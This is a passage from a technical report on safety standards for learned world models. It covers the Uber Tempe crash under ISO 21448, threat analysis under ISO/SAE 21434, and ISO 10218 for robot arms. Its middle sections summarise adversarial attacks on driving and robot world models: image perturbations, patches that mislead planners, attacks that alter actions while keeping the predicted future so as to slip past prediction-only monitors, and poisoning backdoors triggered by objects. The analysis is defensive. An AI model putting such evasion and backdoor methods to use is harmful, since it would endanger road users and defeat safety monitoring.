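| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
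| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path; the car plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognizes an emergency |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gently |
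| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

None of the predicted paths crossed the road. The car slowed slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

Simply extending the woman's path in a straight line would have worked better. NTSB's positions and lane widths imply that she was walking at roughly 1.7 metres per second. Extrapolating from her first 1.7 seconds on the sensors puts her in the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software found her there. When she entered the left lane, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was still 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking at less than 3 m/s², well within the system's limits.

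### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard, looked for another path and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

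After that second, the car braked if braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The limit on how fast the braking could build up mattered as well as the second lost to suppressed braking. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Without the suppression, the brakes would still have needed more than a second to reach the permitted force. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would then have hit her at 50 km/h or more instead of 63, or at about 35 km/h with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. Avoiding the collision comfortably would have required a correct prediction in the preceding four seconds.

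The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could recognize pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo's system was close to the independent safety layer that a learned planner needs, since it did not rely on Uber's object classifications or predicted paths. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without replacing its full capabilities.

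### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. It said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system.

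NTSB listed three contributing factors that it traced to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Supervisors had caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, yet NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun testing with one person in the car instead of two. NTSB also listed two contributing factors outside Uber: the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of such tests was insufficient.

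Automation complacency means that people supervising a machine stop paying enough attention to it. Research cited by the NTSB found that supervisors detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. A better predictor may therefore make the human operator a weaker safeguard. A safety case that relies on an operator should include measurements of operators' attention after weeks of uneventful driving.

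### The crash in the terms of ISO 21448

The central term in ISO (2022) is functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can remain harmless for years until a specific circumstance in the world, called a triggering condition, activates it.

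Uber's software had insufficiencies of both specification and performance. In specifying it, the designers left out the possibility that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, made the software ignore an object's earlier positions whenever the object's class changed, and included a one-second delay before braking. The performance insufficiency was the software's failure to settle on the right class for a woman with a bicycle.

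The triggering condition is harder to identify. In one passage of its report, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. In another, it explains that the software could identify pedestrians but did not predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk, which would make the misclassification a separate problem. If the missing crosswalk caused the misclassification, engineers need to test scenes of people crossing away from crosswalks. If the bicycle caused it, they also need to test scenes of people with prams, wheelchairs and shopping trolleys, including on crosswalks.

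The operator's phone use fits what ISO calls "indirect misuse". This is foreseeable behaviour that does not cause the system's error but makes it harder to control, such as a driver falling asleep. A system that can neither prevent such misuse nor detect and mitigate it has a second functional insufficiency. Uber's inward-facing camera recorded every glance at the phone, but no system in the car responded to them.

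ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. This table illustrates the areas with examples from the Uber case.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian on a crosswalk | Area 2: a pedestrian crossing elsewhere |
| Unknown | Area 4: an unfamiliar object that the car handles correctly | Area 3: a person with a bicycle whose class keeps changing |

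Engineers test the scenarios in Area 2 and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Area 3 requires a search for scenarios that nobody has listed, and ISO gave that search its own clause in the draft standard.

The Tempe crash belongs partly to each of these two areas. Uber used motorized dummies on a closed course to train operators for jaywalking pedestrians, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. People in the company therefore knew the scenario, but the software's specification did not cover it. They had presumably not foreseen that the software would reclassify a person with a bicycle several times within seconds and lose track of her movement each time.

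ISO 21448 lists several kinds of measures against such risks, and Uber used most of them after the crash. It modified the system to keep an object's earlier positions, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and stop suppressing braking. Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on. Uber restricted automated driving to a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h. Against misuse, it put a second person back in the car and added a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber reported that false alarms had not increased without action suppression, but that result comes from driving at 40 km/h or less, and the car in Tempe was travelling at 72 km/h.

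The final edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on monitoring in the field. Uber already had a form of such monitoring before the crash, since operators could tag unusual behaviour on a tablet. But the tablet displayed only the route and the car's movement, so operators had nothing to tag if the software misclassified a pedestrian who was in no danger. Searching the data recorded on earlier drives for objects that changed class several times within a few seconds might have revealed the weakness before the crash.

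### What a world model would change

A world model that predicts in latent space does not need to sort objects into four classes and assign a goal to each. If its input covers the last few seconds, that input includes the woman's movement across the lanes, and a change of label cannot remove it. This would avoid the most damaging error in the Tempe crash. The benefit depends on the input, because a model that encodes only the latest camera image has no direct measure of speed. A model with a two-second memory has no record of a child who walked behind a parked van three seconds ago.

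Action suppression could remain even if a learned world model replaced Uber's predictor. Uber added it as a separate rule because it feared false alarms, and a team whose world model predicts too many collisions would have the same reason to add one.

A learned world model could also predict the wrong path in a form that is harder to notice. Driving recordings presumably contain many cyclists riding along a lane and very few people pushing bicycles across a wide road at night. A model trained on them may generate a smooth, realistic future in which the bicycle rolls along the left lane. Uber's software made the same mistake 2.5 seconds before impact, but it recorded the object's class and lane. A latent prediction would contain no such labels, and if engineers turned it into video, the video would show an ordinary traffic scene.

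The model could also get the effect of the car's own braking wrong. Because human drivers nearly always brake for a person in the road, the recordings rarely show a collision. A model that learns that collisions are rare, but not that braking prevents them, will predict no collision whatever the car does. The planner would then score braking no higher than driving on.

Engineers can check for this by giving the model one scene and two actions, constant speed and braking at 7 m/s². After two seconds, the car's predicted positions should be 14 metres apart. If they are much closer together, the action has too little effect on the model's prediction. The pedestrian's reaction is harder to check because no formula gives the right answer.

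### Three million hours

Such checks find particular errors, but a safety case also needs an accident rate. ISO uses "acceptance criterion" to mean the level of risk that counts as reasonable, for example one accident per a given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is the test result that supports the claim that the system meets this criterion. One of ISO's examples is an endurance run of "Y" hours without hazardous behaviour.

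Y follows from the rate and the required confidence. Suppose hazardous events happen independently of each other at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below some limit $\lambda_0$, the test must be long enough that a system at the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

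$$e^{-\lambda_0 T}\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T\ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda_0}\approx\frac{3.0}{\lambda_0}.$$

A limit of one event per million hours requires about 3 million hours of testing without any event. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, which would have needed more than eight years of driving day and night to complete the required hours. By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times. The crash car had passed the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes earlier, on its previous loop, so 50,000 loops come to roughly 20,000 hours, less than 1 per cent of the requirement. Even if no hazardous events had occurred in those hours, they would only have shown that such events happen less than about once every 6,500 hours.

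The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test roads resemble the roads the car will later drive on. Uber's system was still in development. Strictly speaking, every update to a planner or world model restarts the count of test hours, unless the developers can show why the older hours still apply.

### Whether simulated hours can count

Most of the 3 million hours would be uneventful, and a simulator can skip those. Suppose a car meets a person crossing away from a crosswalk once every ten hours. To keep this hazard below one event per million hours, the car may fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. Showing this would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure. At ten seconds each, they would take about 833 hours of simulated driving.

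Replaying recordings does not provide these encounters. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to Uber, the new version would have classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But the data came from a car that did not brake. Once the new software slows the car, its sensors should receive data that the recording does not contain. Uber's engineers also knew this scenario when they changed the software, so the rerun is very weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

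A generative world model can produce the missing data. It can show what the cameras would have seen if the car had braked, then repeat the encounter with heavier rain or a faster pedestrian. The automated-driving developers Waymo and Wayve have built world models that generate driving scenes. These models make simulated encounters easy to produce, but developers still have to show that the outcomes match reality.

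Let $p_{sim}$ be the probability that the car fails in a simulated encounter, and $d$ the probability that it passes in the simulator but fails in the matching real encounter. The real failure probability then satisfies

$$p_{real}\le p_{sim}+d.$$

The 300,000 simulated encounters bound only $p_{sim}$. To bound $d$, developers need real tests matched with simulated ones. If 30 track tests all agree with the simulator, $d$ could still be almost 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and so could the real failure probability. Showing that $d$ is at most one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 matched real tests, again all in agreement, and the simulator was meant to avoid that much real testing.

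This is the worst case, because it treats every test as pass or fail. Developers learn more from each test if they compare measured quantities, such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. If the simulator is reliably accurate to within 20 centimetres and the simulated car always keeps two metres away, a collision is unlikely. But someone must justify assuming that accuracy in conditions that no track test covered. The laws of motion help justify the braking distance in a conventional simulator, but a learned simulator may not obey them outside its training data.

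The Tempe investigation includes a small comparison of simulation with a physical test. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British organization, reproduced the situation on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This result broadly agrees with Volvo's and is good evidence that the factory system would have helped. It does not establish a failure rate, and Volvo's simulated variations did not include a pedestrian who hesitates or turns back.

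The inequality also covers only encounters that the simulator can generate. Hazards that it never generates add to the real rate, and more simulated hours do not reduce them. If Uber had built a simulator in which pedestrians had the same goals as in its driving software, none would have crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and the car would have passed the simulated tests. Learned simulators can have similar gaps in situations that their recordings rarely cover. A planner trained on the same recordings is likely to be weak in the same situations.

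Developers can look for these gaps without waiting for a failure by collecting new recordings from ordinary cars with human drivers and counting the situations that the simulator cannot reproduce. This is much cheaper than testing for collisions, but it will still miss situations that arise once in millions of hours.

Stanford Law School's rule of validating a learned environment for its intended use makes sense here, because finding failures requires much less of a simulator than proving that they are rare. If a generated scene ends in a collision, engineers can check it on a track and discard it if the simulator was wrong. A million generated hours without a collision cannot replace real driving until the developers have bounded both $d$ and what the generator leaves out. A few dozen track tests cannot establish those bounds for a rate of one event per million hours.

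### What the crash record made visible

NTSB investigators could see from the records that the sensors had detected the woman early enough, but the software had misclassified her, predicted the wrong paths for her and delayed braking for a second. The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction, and the streaming company's records showed that a programme was playing.

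The investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's own modules and found them consistent. They had no second source for the classes and predicted paths, which came only from Uber. The record also gave no reason for the class "vehicle", and a communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

Uber's software produced class labels because its path predictor needed them. A planner that works on latent states does not need labels such as "bicycle", so its logs will not contain them unless the developers add a component that produces them. Investigators could tell from the camera images, latent states and brake commands that the car had not braked, but not whether the model had lost track of the woman, predicted that she would stop, or predicted the collision and scored it as acceptable.

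Investigators could answer some of these questions by rerunning the model, but only with the same sensor data and the exact version of the weights. For a planner that draws its candidate actions at random, they would also need the random numbers. Stanford Law School calls for a time-stamped record that connects what the system perceived, the state it inferred and the action it took, together with the model version, the safety layer's decisions and any human intervention. Developers have to build in this recording before the car drives, because nobody can recover discarded latent states or overwritten weights after a crash.

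## ISO/SAE 21434 and attacks on driving world models

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the harm that can follow when somebody tampers with a vehicle, which nobody did to Uber's test car in Tempe. It applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles if their development or modification began after the standard was published. The standard gives carmakers a method for deciding what to protect and how well. SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021) gives the publication date as 31 August 2021 and notes that the standard prescribes no particular technology.

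### From an asset to a risk value

The method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), starts from an item, which is one or more components that implement a vehicle function such as emergency braking. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describe the steps, which work as follows for forged braking messages.

1. Engineers list the assets, meaning objects that have value or contribute to it. The messages that tell the brakes to engage are an asset, and their integrity needs protection. The engineers also describe a damage scenario, the harm that follows if that protection fails. Here the car doesn't brake and hits a pedestrian.
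2. They write threat scenarios, which describe how the asset could lose its protection. Somebody might send forged messages over the car's internal network.
3. They rate the impact of the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The safety rating comes from the severity scale of ISO 26262, so a likely death counts as severe.
4. They look for attack paths, the sets of deliberate actions that would make the threat scenario happen.
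5. They rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, they can use the highest rating.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. They avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. If they share it, or retain it because of an assumption, they record the reason as a cybersecurity claim, which somebody can then monitor.

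Many companies use a matrix for step 6. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes one in which severe impact gives a risk value of 5 if feasibility is high and 3 if it is low. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how often a car is in a dangerous situation. ISO/SAE 21434 uses feasibility instead. Attacks have no natural frequency because attackers choose the time and place.

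The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods. One adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. Another uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The simplest depends only on whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, locally or by physical access. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that a more remote attacker gets a higher feasibility rating.

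### Duties after the sale and UN Regulation No. 155

Once the cars are on the road, the carmaker has to keep collecting information about new attacks and weaknesses and decide which of it concerns its products. If a weakness does, engineers analyse whether somebody could exploit it, then rate and treat the risk. For actual attacks, the company needs a response plan that assigns responsibilities and sets out remedies. A carmaker whose planner uses a world model therefore has to evaluate newly published attacks on such planners. If the remedy is retraining, the new weights also fall under the rules for software updates.

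UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers in countries that apply it to have a cybersecurity management system, which is a set of company processes for handling cyber risk. According to TÜV NORD's *ISO/SAE 21434:2021*, a carmaker can demonstrate compliance with the regulation by following the standard, and can require its key suppliers to follow the standard too. ISO is preparing a new edition of its guidelines for auditing these management systems. Even if an auditor finds that a company's process for analysing threats is sound, its world model may still be vulnerable to particular attacks.

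### Three experiments on attacked world models

Three research groups published attacks on world models in 2026 that are directly relevant here. All three ran their experiments entirely on computers, and only one studied driving.

In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer2, which generate driving video off board. Each model works from a detailed road map and boxes marking the positions of vehicles and people. The attackers knew the models' weights but could not change them. They slightly disturbed how the models process the map and boxes, so that the video still looked normal but showed the wrong events. In one video a green light became red, and in another a car vanished.

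The language model GPT-5 and volunteers with driving experience scored the videos for wrong objects, impossible motion and inappropriate reactions to danger. The attack on DriveDreamer2 succeeded in 55 of 100 videos by the volunteers' scores but in only 30 by GPT-5's, so an automatic check would have missed many of the altered videos. Guo and colleagues give no success score for unattacked videos. Generated cars sometimes vanish without an attack, so some of the 55 might have failed anyway.

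They then measured how the videos affect other systems. A detector of vehicles and other objects scored 30.2 out of 100 without generated training data, 30.9 with normal videos from DriveDreamer and 29.8 with attacked ones, which was slightly worse than using none. In a planning test, the average position error rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres and the collision rate from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent. The test used only recorded drives and the results have no error ranges, so the small rise in collisions is weak evidence.

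*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes attacks on world-action models that control simulated robot arms. These models learn to predict the future and the robot's next movements together. The attacker made small changes to the camera image before the model received it, and could observe the model's outputs but not its weights. On 40 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, one model's success rate fell from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent. On the RoboTwin benchmark, the corresponding model's success rate fell only from 92.1 to 84.4 per cent.

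The widely quoted fall to 43.1 per cent is for a variant that does not generate a predicted future during operation. Two variants that do generate one fell from about 98 per cent to 61.5 and 66.1 per cent. Li and colleagues also tried to change the action while preserving the predicted future, because a safety check that reads only the prediction would miss such an attack. This version did almost as much damage, but in their direct comparison it reduced the shift in the predicted future by only 7 per cent, from 14.01 to 13.04 on their distance scale. The result is a good reason not to trust the prediction alone, but it does not show that the attack would escape a working monitor.

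The experiments were limited to simulation because a physical robot under attack could drop objects or hit people nearby. The assumed access also limits what the result means for a car, because somebody who can replace the camera image inside a vehicle may be able to interfere with other data there.

The third attack targets the planner's choice between plans. A planner may compare hundreds of predicted futures, but only the few with the best scores affect what it does. In *TRAP*, Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026) designed a patch in the camera image that lowers the scores of those few, so that the planner can choose a worse plan. They had access to the model's weights but did not change them.

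On simulated movement tasks, the attack did the most damage to TD-MPC2, which compares plans while it acts, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. Its score fell by 98.4 per cent for making a simulated cheetah run and by 92.4 per cent for a walking figure. DreamerV3, which uses predicted futures mainly to train its behaviour in advance, lost between 9.8 and 69.8 per cent of its score on four such tasks. This difference is consistent with the idea that planning during operation gives an attacker more to exploit, although the two systems also differ in other ways. DreamerV3 also lost more than 90 per cent of its score in each of four video games, but a random patch did nearly as much damage there.

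Related work gives some idea of how far these results might carry over to real roads. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches meant for physical use on recorded drives. One driving planner lost at most 3.3 per cent of its score to such a patch, though digital changes to the image harmed it substantially. A second paper called *TRAP* (2026) used a printed patch in front of a real robot arm, but the arm's controller was not an explicit world model. *SteerTrace* (2026) describes an attack that steers a world-action model towards a chosen movement, which earlier attacks on such models did not do. An arm steered this way is more dangerous than one that only fails at its task, for example by dropping a cup.

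### A threat analysis for the attacked videos

A carmaker might train its object detector partly on video from a model like DriveDreamer2. The item would then have to be the function in the car that was trained on this video, because the generator runs in a data centre and is not part of the vehicle.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Detection of vehicles and people for automated driving |
| Asset | Generated training video; its integrity needs protection |
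| Damage scenario | The car detects another road user too late and hits them |
| Threat scenario | Somebody disturbs the generator, and the training video shows false events |
| Impact | Severe, because the collision can kill |
| Attack path | An intruder gains access to video production, and the altered videos pass the checks and enter the training set |
| Feasibility | Low: the attacker needs the model's weights, expert knowledge and access to the company's systems |
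| Risk value | 3 |
| Treatment | Reduce: restrict access, have people review samples, and compare detectors trained with and without the videos |

The entries follow the standard's steps, but the ratings were chosen for this example, and the feasibility rating is the least certain. If the production system is reachable over a network, engineers who use the attack-vector method would rate feasibility high, and the risk value would be 5. The same attack can therefore have a risk value of 3 or 5, depending on which of the annex's examples the company follows.

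The impact rating is also a poor fit, because it describes a fatal collision, while the experiment found that the attack made the detector slightly worse on average. In a large fleet, that could still cause deaths, but nobody could attribute a particular collision to the attack. Neither the impact scale nor the feasibility scale measures how much more often collisions would happen.

### Assets inside a world model

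If the world model runs in the car as a planner, engineers have to include assets that a conventional analysis would not contain. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) treats every part of such a system as an asset, from the encoder to the memory.

| Asset | Loss of integrity | Possible result in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state | It no longer matches the surroundings | A pedestrian is missing from the start of every prediction |
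| Predicted futures | They do not follow from the state and the action | The car seems to pass a cyclist safely when it would hit them |
| Ranking of plans | A dangerous plan scores better than a safe one | The car drives on although it also considered braking |
| Training data | They teach a false relation between action and result | The model underestimates a danger wherever a certain object appears |

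Engineers usually protect software integrity by checking a digital signature. In Duan and colleagues' attack, the signature on the world model's weights remains valid because the attacker changes only the image. The latent state has no signature, because the car computes it from each new image and nobody has a correct copy to compare it with. If the safety layer uses the same encoder, the wrong latent state also reaches the component that should stop the car.

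The disturbance from an attacked image can persist after the image is gone. Duan and colleagues compared predictions from normal and attacked images and found that the latent states moved apart within a few steps and stayed apart. Parmar measured the disturbance one step after an altered input. It was 2.26 times as large in a small model with memory as in a model without memory, but the ratio was 0.65 in a second design, so the architecture can either amplify or dampen an attack.

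Li and colleagues' attack affects the match between the predicted future and the action. None of the four assets covers this match alone, so a threat analysis should list it as a separate asset.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in a model's training data. Liu and colleagues explain that poisoned drives can look realistic while teaching a false rule, such as that a dangerous lane change has a low cost. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain object or situation appears. In a world model, this trigger might remove an obstacle from the predicted future. The backdoor would be hard to detect from average prediction error, because it causes errors only when the trigger is present.

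*BadDreamer* (2026) studies this kind of attack on world models that generate driving video, which depend on large collections of recorded drives. The problem can also reinforce itself, because a system that learns from its own experience may, as Liu and colleagues warn, store the result of an attack as an ordinary example and train on it later.

Duan and colleagues call their attack a backdoor, but they did not tamper with the training data. A developer therefore needs a model that tolerates altered images to defend against their patch, rather than the clean data and retraining that a poisoned model would require.

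### Why the feasibility scales fit badly

The usual scales for rating attack feasibility suit an attacker who has to get into a particular car. Opening a control unit takes time, tools and unsupervised access to the vehicle, and the attacker has to repeat much of that work for the next car. But an attacker can also put a harmful pattern beside a road without touching a car, exposing every passing vehicle that uses the same planner. An expert may need weeks to design the pattern, but copies can then be made with a printer.

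The attack-vector method has no suitable category for this attack. The attacker uses no network, which suggests a low rating, but also needs no physical access to the car. GlobalPlatform's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how thoroughly developers must work on a requirement. These levels depend partly on the attack vector, so a poor choice of category could also lead to less thorough testing.

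The window of opportunity for poisoning training data can close before the car exists. Parmar describes a supply-chain attacker who has only partial knowledge of the models being attacked and plants data in a collection that others use to train them. Such an attacker may not know which carmaker will use the data. This attack would rate as difficult on a scale that gives points for knowledge of the item and access to it, although the attacker needs neither in the usual sense.

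Attacks on world models can also succeed partially, whereas forged braking messages usually either work or fail. Duan and colleagues' method reduced performance by about 10 per cent on one task and nearly 100 per cent on another, so engineers would need to test their own planner before rating the feasibility of serious harm. There is currently too little evidence from cars on real roads to justify a high rating in every case.

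Because the standard does not prescribe a scale, a carmaker can already add criteria for how many vehicles an attack reaches and how easily others can copy it. For more official guidance, carmakers may have to wait for the second edition, which Eaton (2025) expected to include at least two worked examples of threat analysis. Eaton expected its development to begin in 2026 and take more than three years.

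### When an attack looks like a performance weakness

Suppose a car brakes too late behind a van with a patterned advertisement on its doors. The security team finds no intrusion or altered software, so it concludes that the planner misjudged an unusual scene, which is a SOTIF problem. The SOTIF team finds that the car brakes correctly without the advertisement and suspects that somebody designed the pattern to cause the failure. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so the SOTIF team also has a sound reason to pass the case to the other team.

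Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same perception failure. The car's own data may therefore not show whether a failure was an attack or an accident. The attack experiments by Li and Duan and their colleagues provide direct evidence on this question because they also tested random disturbances of the same kind and strength as the attacks.

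| Test | Loss with a random disturbance | Loss with the designed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first model that predicts futures | 27.1 percentage points | 36.6 percentage points |
| Li and colleagues, second model that predicts futures | 23.2 percentage points | 32.3 percentage points |
| Duan and colleagues, DreamerV3, Seaquest (video game) | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, TD-MPC2, running cheetah | 9.3% | 98.4% |
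| Duan and colleagues, TD-MPC2, walking figure | 1.9% | 92.4% |

In Li and colleagues' tests, random noise caused more than 70 per cent as much damage as the designed attack. In Seaquest, any patch ruined the score. These models have a weakness that a dirty lens or a sticker might also expose, so the SOTIF team should treat it as a general weakness. The TD-MPC2 planner, by contrast, tolerated a random patch well on these two tasks but failed almost completely with the designed one.

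SOTIF and security teams estimate risk differently, so leaving a weakness to only one of them is risky. A SOTIF team might accept a triggering condition that occurs once in ten million hours of driving, but an attacker who learns of it can create it every day on a busy road. Liu and colleagues note that attackers can search for surfaces, lighting or objects that a model handles badly, without changing the model. The SOTIF team therefore has to share its list of accepted weaknesses with the security team, which should rate each one as a possible attack path.

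### Evidence for telling them apart

Investigators first need to know whether the model received the image that the camera took. If the camera signs each image and the car stores both the signed image and the one the model received, a difference between them shows that something altered the image on the way. The cause could be an attack like Li and colleagues' or a fault in the electronics. If the images match, the cause lies in the scene, the model or its training data.

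From the scene, investigators need the object itself and images from other cars that passed before and after. They can rerun the exact model with the object removed from the image, and again with random patterns of the same size in its place. If most random patterns also make the planner fail, the model has a general weakness. If only the original pattern makes it fail, somebody may have designed that pattern. This test would have worked for the running cheetah but not for Seaquest.

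A pattern that does more harm than 99 random ones may still be a coincidence. A fleet passes millions of signs and advertisements, and investigators examine only the one where a car crashed. Among those millions, some advertisement that was never designed as an attack will do the most harm by chance. The comparison is more convincing if the same pattern turns up in several places or matches a published attack.

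The shape of the disturbance can also help detect an attack. Li and colleagues found that the pixels their attack altered followed the edges of objects and clustered more than random noise did. They measured this on only one model, and an attacker who knows about the test could try to avoid it.

Investigating suspected poisoning requires records from before the car was built. Developers need to record where every recording came from and which recordings were used to train each version of the model. They can then retrain without a suspect source and check whether the failure disappears. For generated video, they should also keep the original map and boxes, the generator's version and its random numbers. Running the generator again with these should reproduce the stored video, and a clear difference would point to interference or a software fault.

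These tests can show that a pattern or a set of recordings caused the failure, but not that anybody meant harm, because an artist's mural and an attacker's pattern can have the same effect on a planner. To establish intent, investigators need evidence about people, such as access logs, messages and witness statements.

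## ISO 10218 and a robot arm that plans with a world model

V-JEPA 2-AC has moved objects with real robot arms, but only in two laboratories. A factory that wanted such an arm beside its workers would have to deal with ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. An arm bolted to a bench has a large advantage over a car because it is usually safe once it stops, whereas stopping a car on a motorway creates a new danger.

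### What the arm learned and how often it succeeded

The researchers first trained the encoder to fill in masked parts of more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained the world model, a network with about 300 million parameters, on the 62 hours of robot recordings. In these recordings, people steered a Franka arm by remote control, and many of the attempts failed. The model received the video and the position of the robot's hand, but no information about what the person was trying to do.

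In the robot tests, the planner looked only one step ahead. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones were rare in the training data, and the arm completed each movement before it received the next. To have the arm carry an object to a destination, they supplied three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near the destination and at the destination. The planner had 4 steps for the first image, 10 for the second and 4 for the third. At 16 seconds a step, the planning alone takes nearly five minutes for all 18 steps.

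*V-JEPA 2* compares the arm with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations and does not plan with a world model. Each made ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, successes in 20 | Octo, successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 20 | 20 |
| Grasp a cup | 13 | 3 |
| Grasp a box | 5 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 3 |
| Move while holding a box | 15 | 14 |
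| Pick up a cup and place it | 16 | 3 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 13 | 2 |

In one of the laboratories the researchers also tried Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It took four minutes per action and never placed an object correctly. V-JEPA 2-AC did well against both competitors, but the samples are small. Thirteen successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 41 and 85 per cent. The arm also placed the box 13 times but managed only 5 grasps in the separate grasping test, which is odd because placing a box requires grasping it. The rates seem to depend a good deal on the trial setup, so a factory could not assume it would get the same ones.

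A missed grasp is mostly a nuisance. Two other errors bear more directly on safety.

The model does not receive the camera's position as input, so it has to infer from the image which direction is "left" for the arm. When the researchers moved the camera around the table, the inferred directions rotated almost in proportion. The average error was 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. For their main experiments, they tried several camera positions by hand and kept one that worked. They describe, but did not use, a correction in which the arm makes random movements and software measures the rotation. In a factory, the camera's position is therefore an assumption of the safety case, and it can become false if someone knocks the tripod.

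The model can also mispredict how far a command will move the arm. In one test the correct movement was 10 cm, but the model gave its best score to a movement of about 5 cm. This does little harm when the arm approaches a target, because it replans and gets there in several steps. If the same error affected a movement away from a person, the arm would end up closer to them than predicted.

RoboJEPA, the 2026 model by Zholus and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a successor, but it cannot plan in real time either.

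### Duties of makers and integrators

ISO 10218, which took nearly eight years to revise, has two parts. Part 1 applies to the robot's manufacturer and part 2 to the integrator, the company that builds the robot into a workplace (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025).

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the new edition of ISO 10218 with the 2011 edition. Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm cannot do anything until it has a gripper, a task and a place to stand. The manufacturer must verify and validate the design and the safety functions, and state in the handbook how reliable each safety function is and how quickly it responds. If the robot cannot limit its own stopping time or distance, the manufacturer must also measure both at 33, 66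 and 100 per cent of speed, load and reach.

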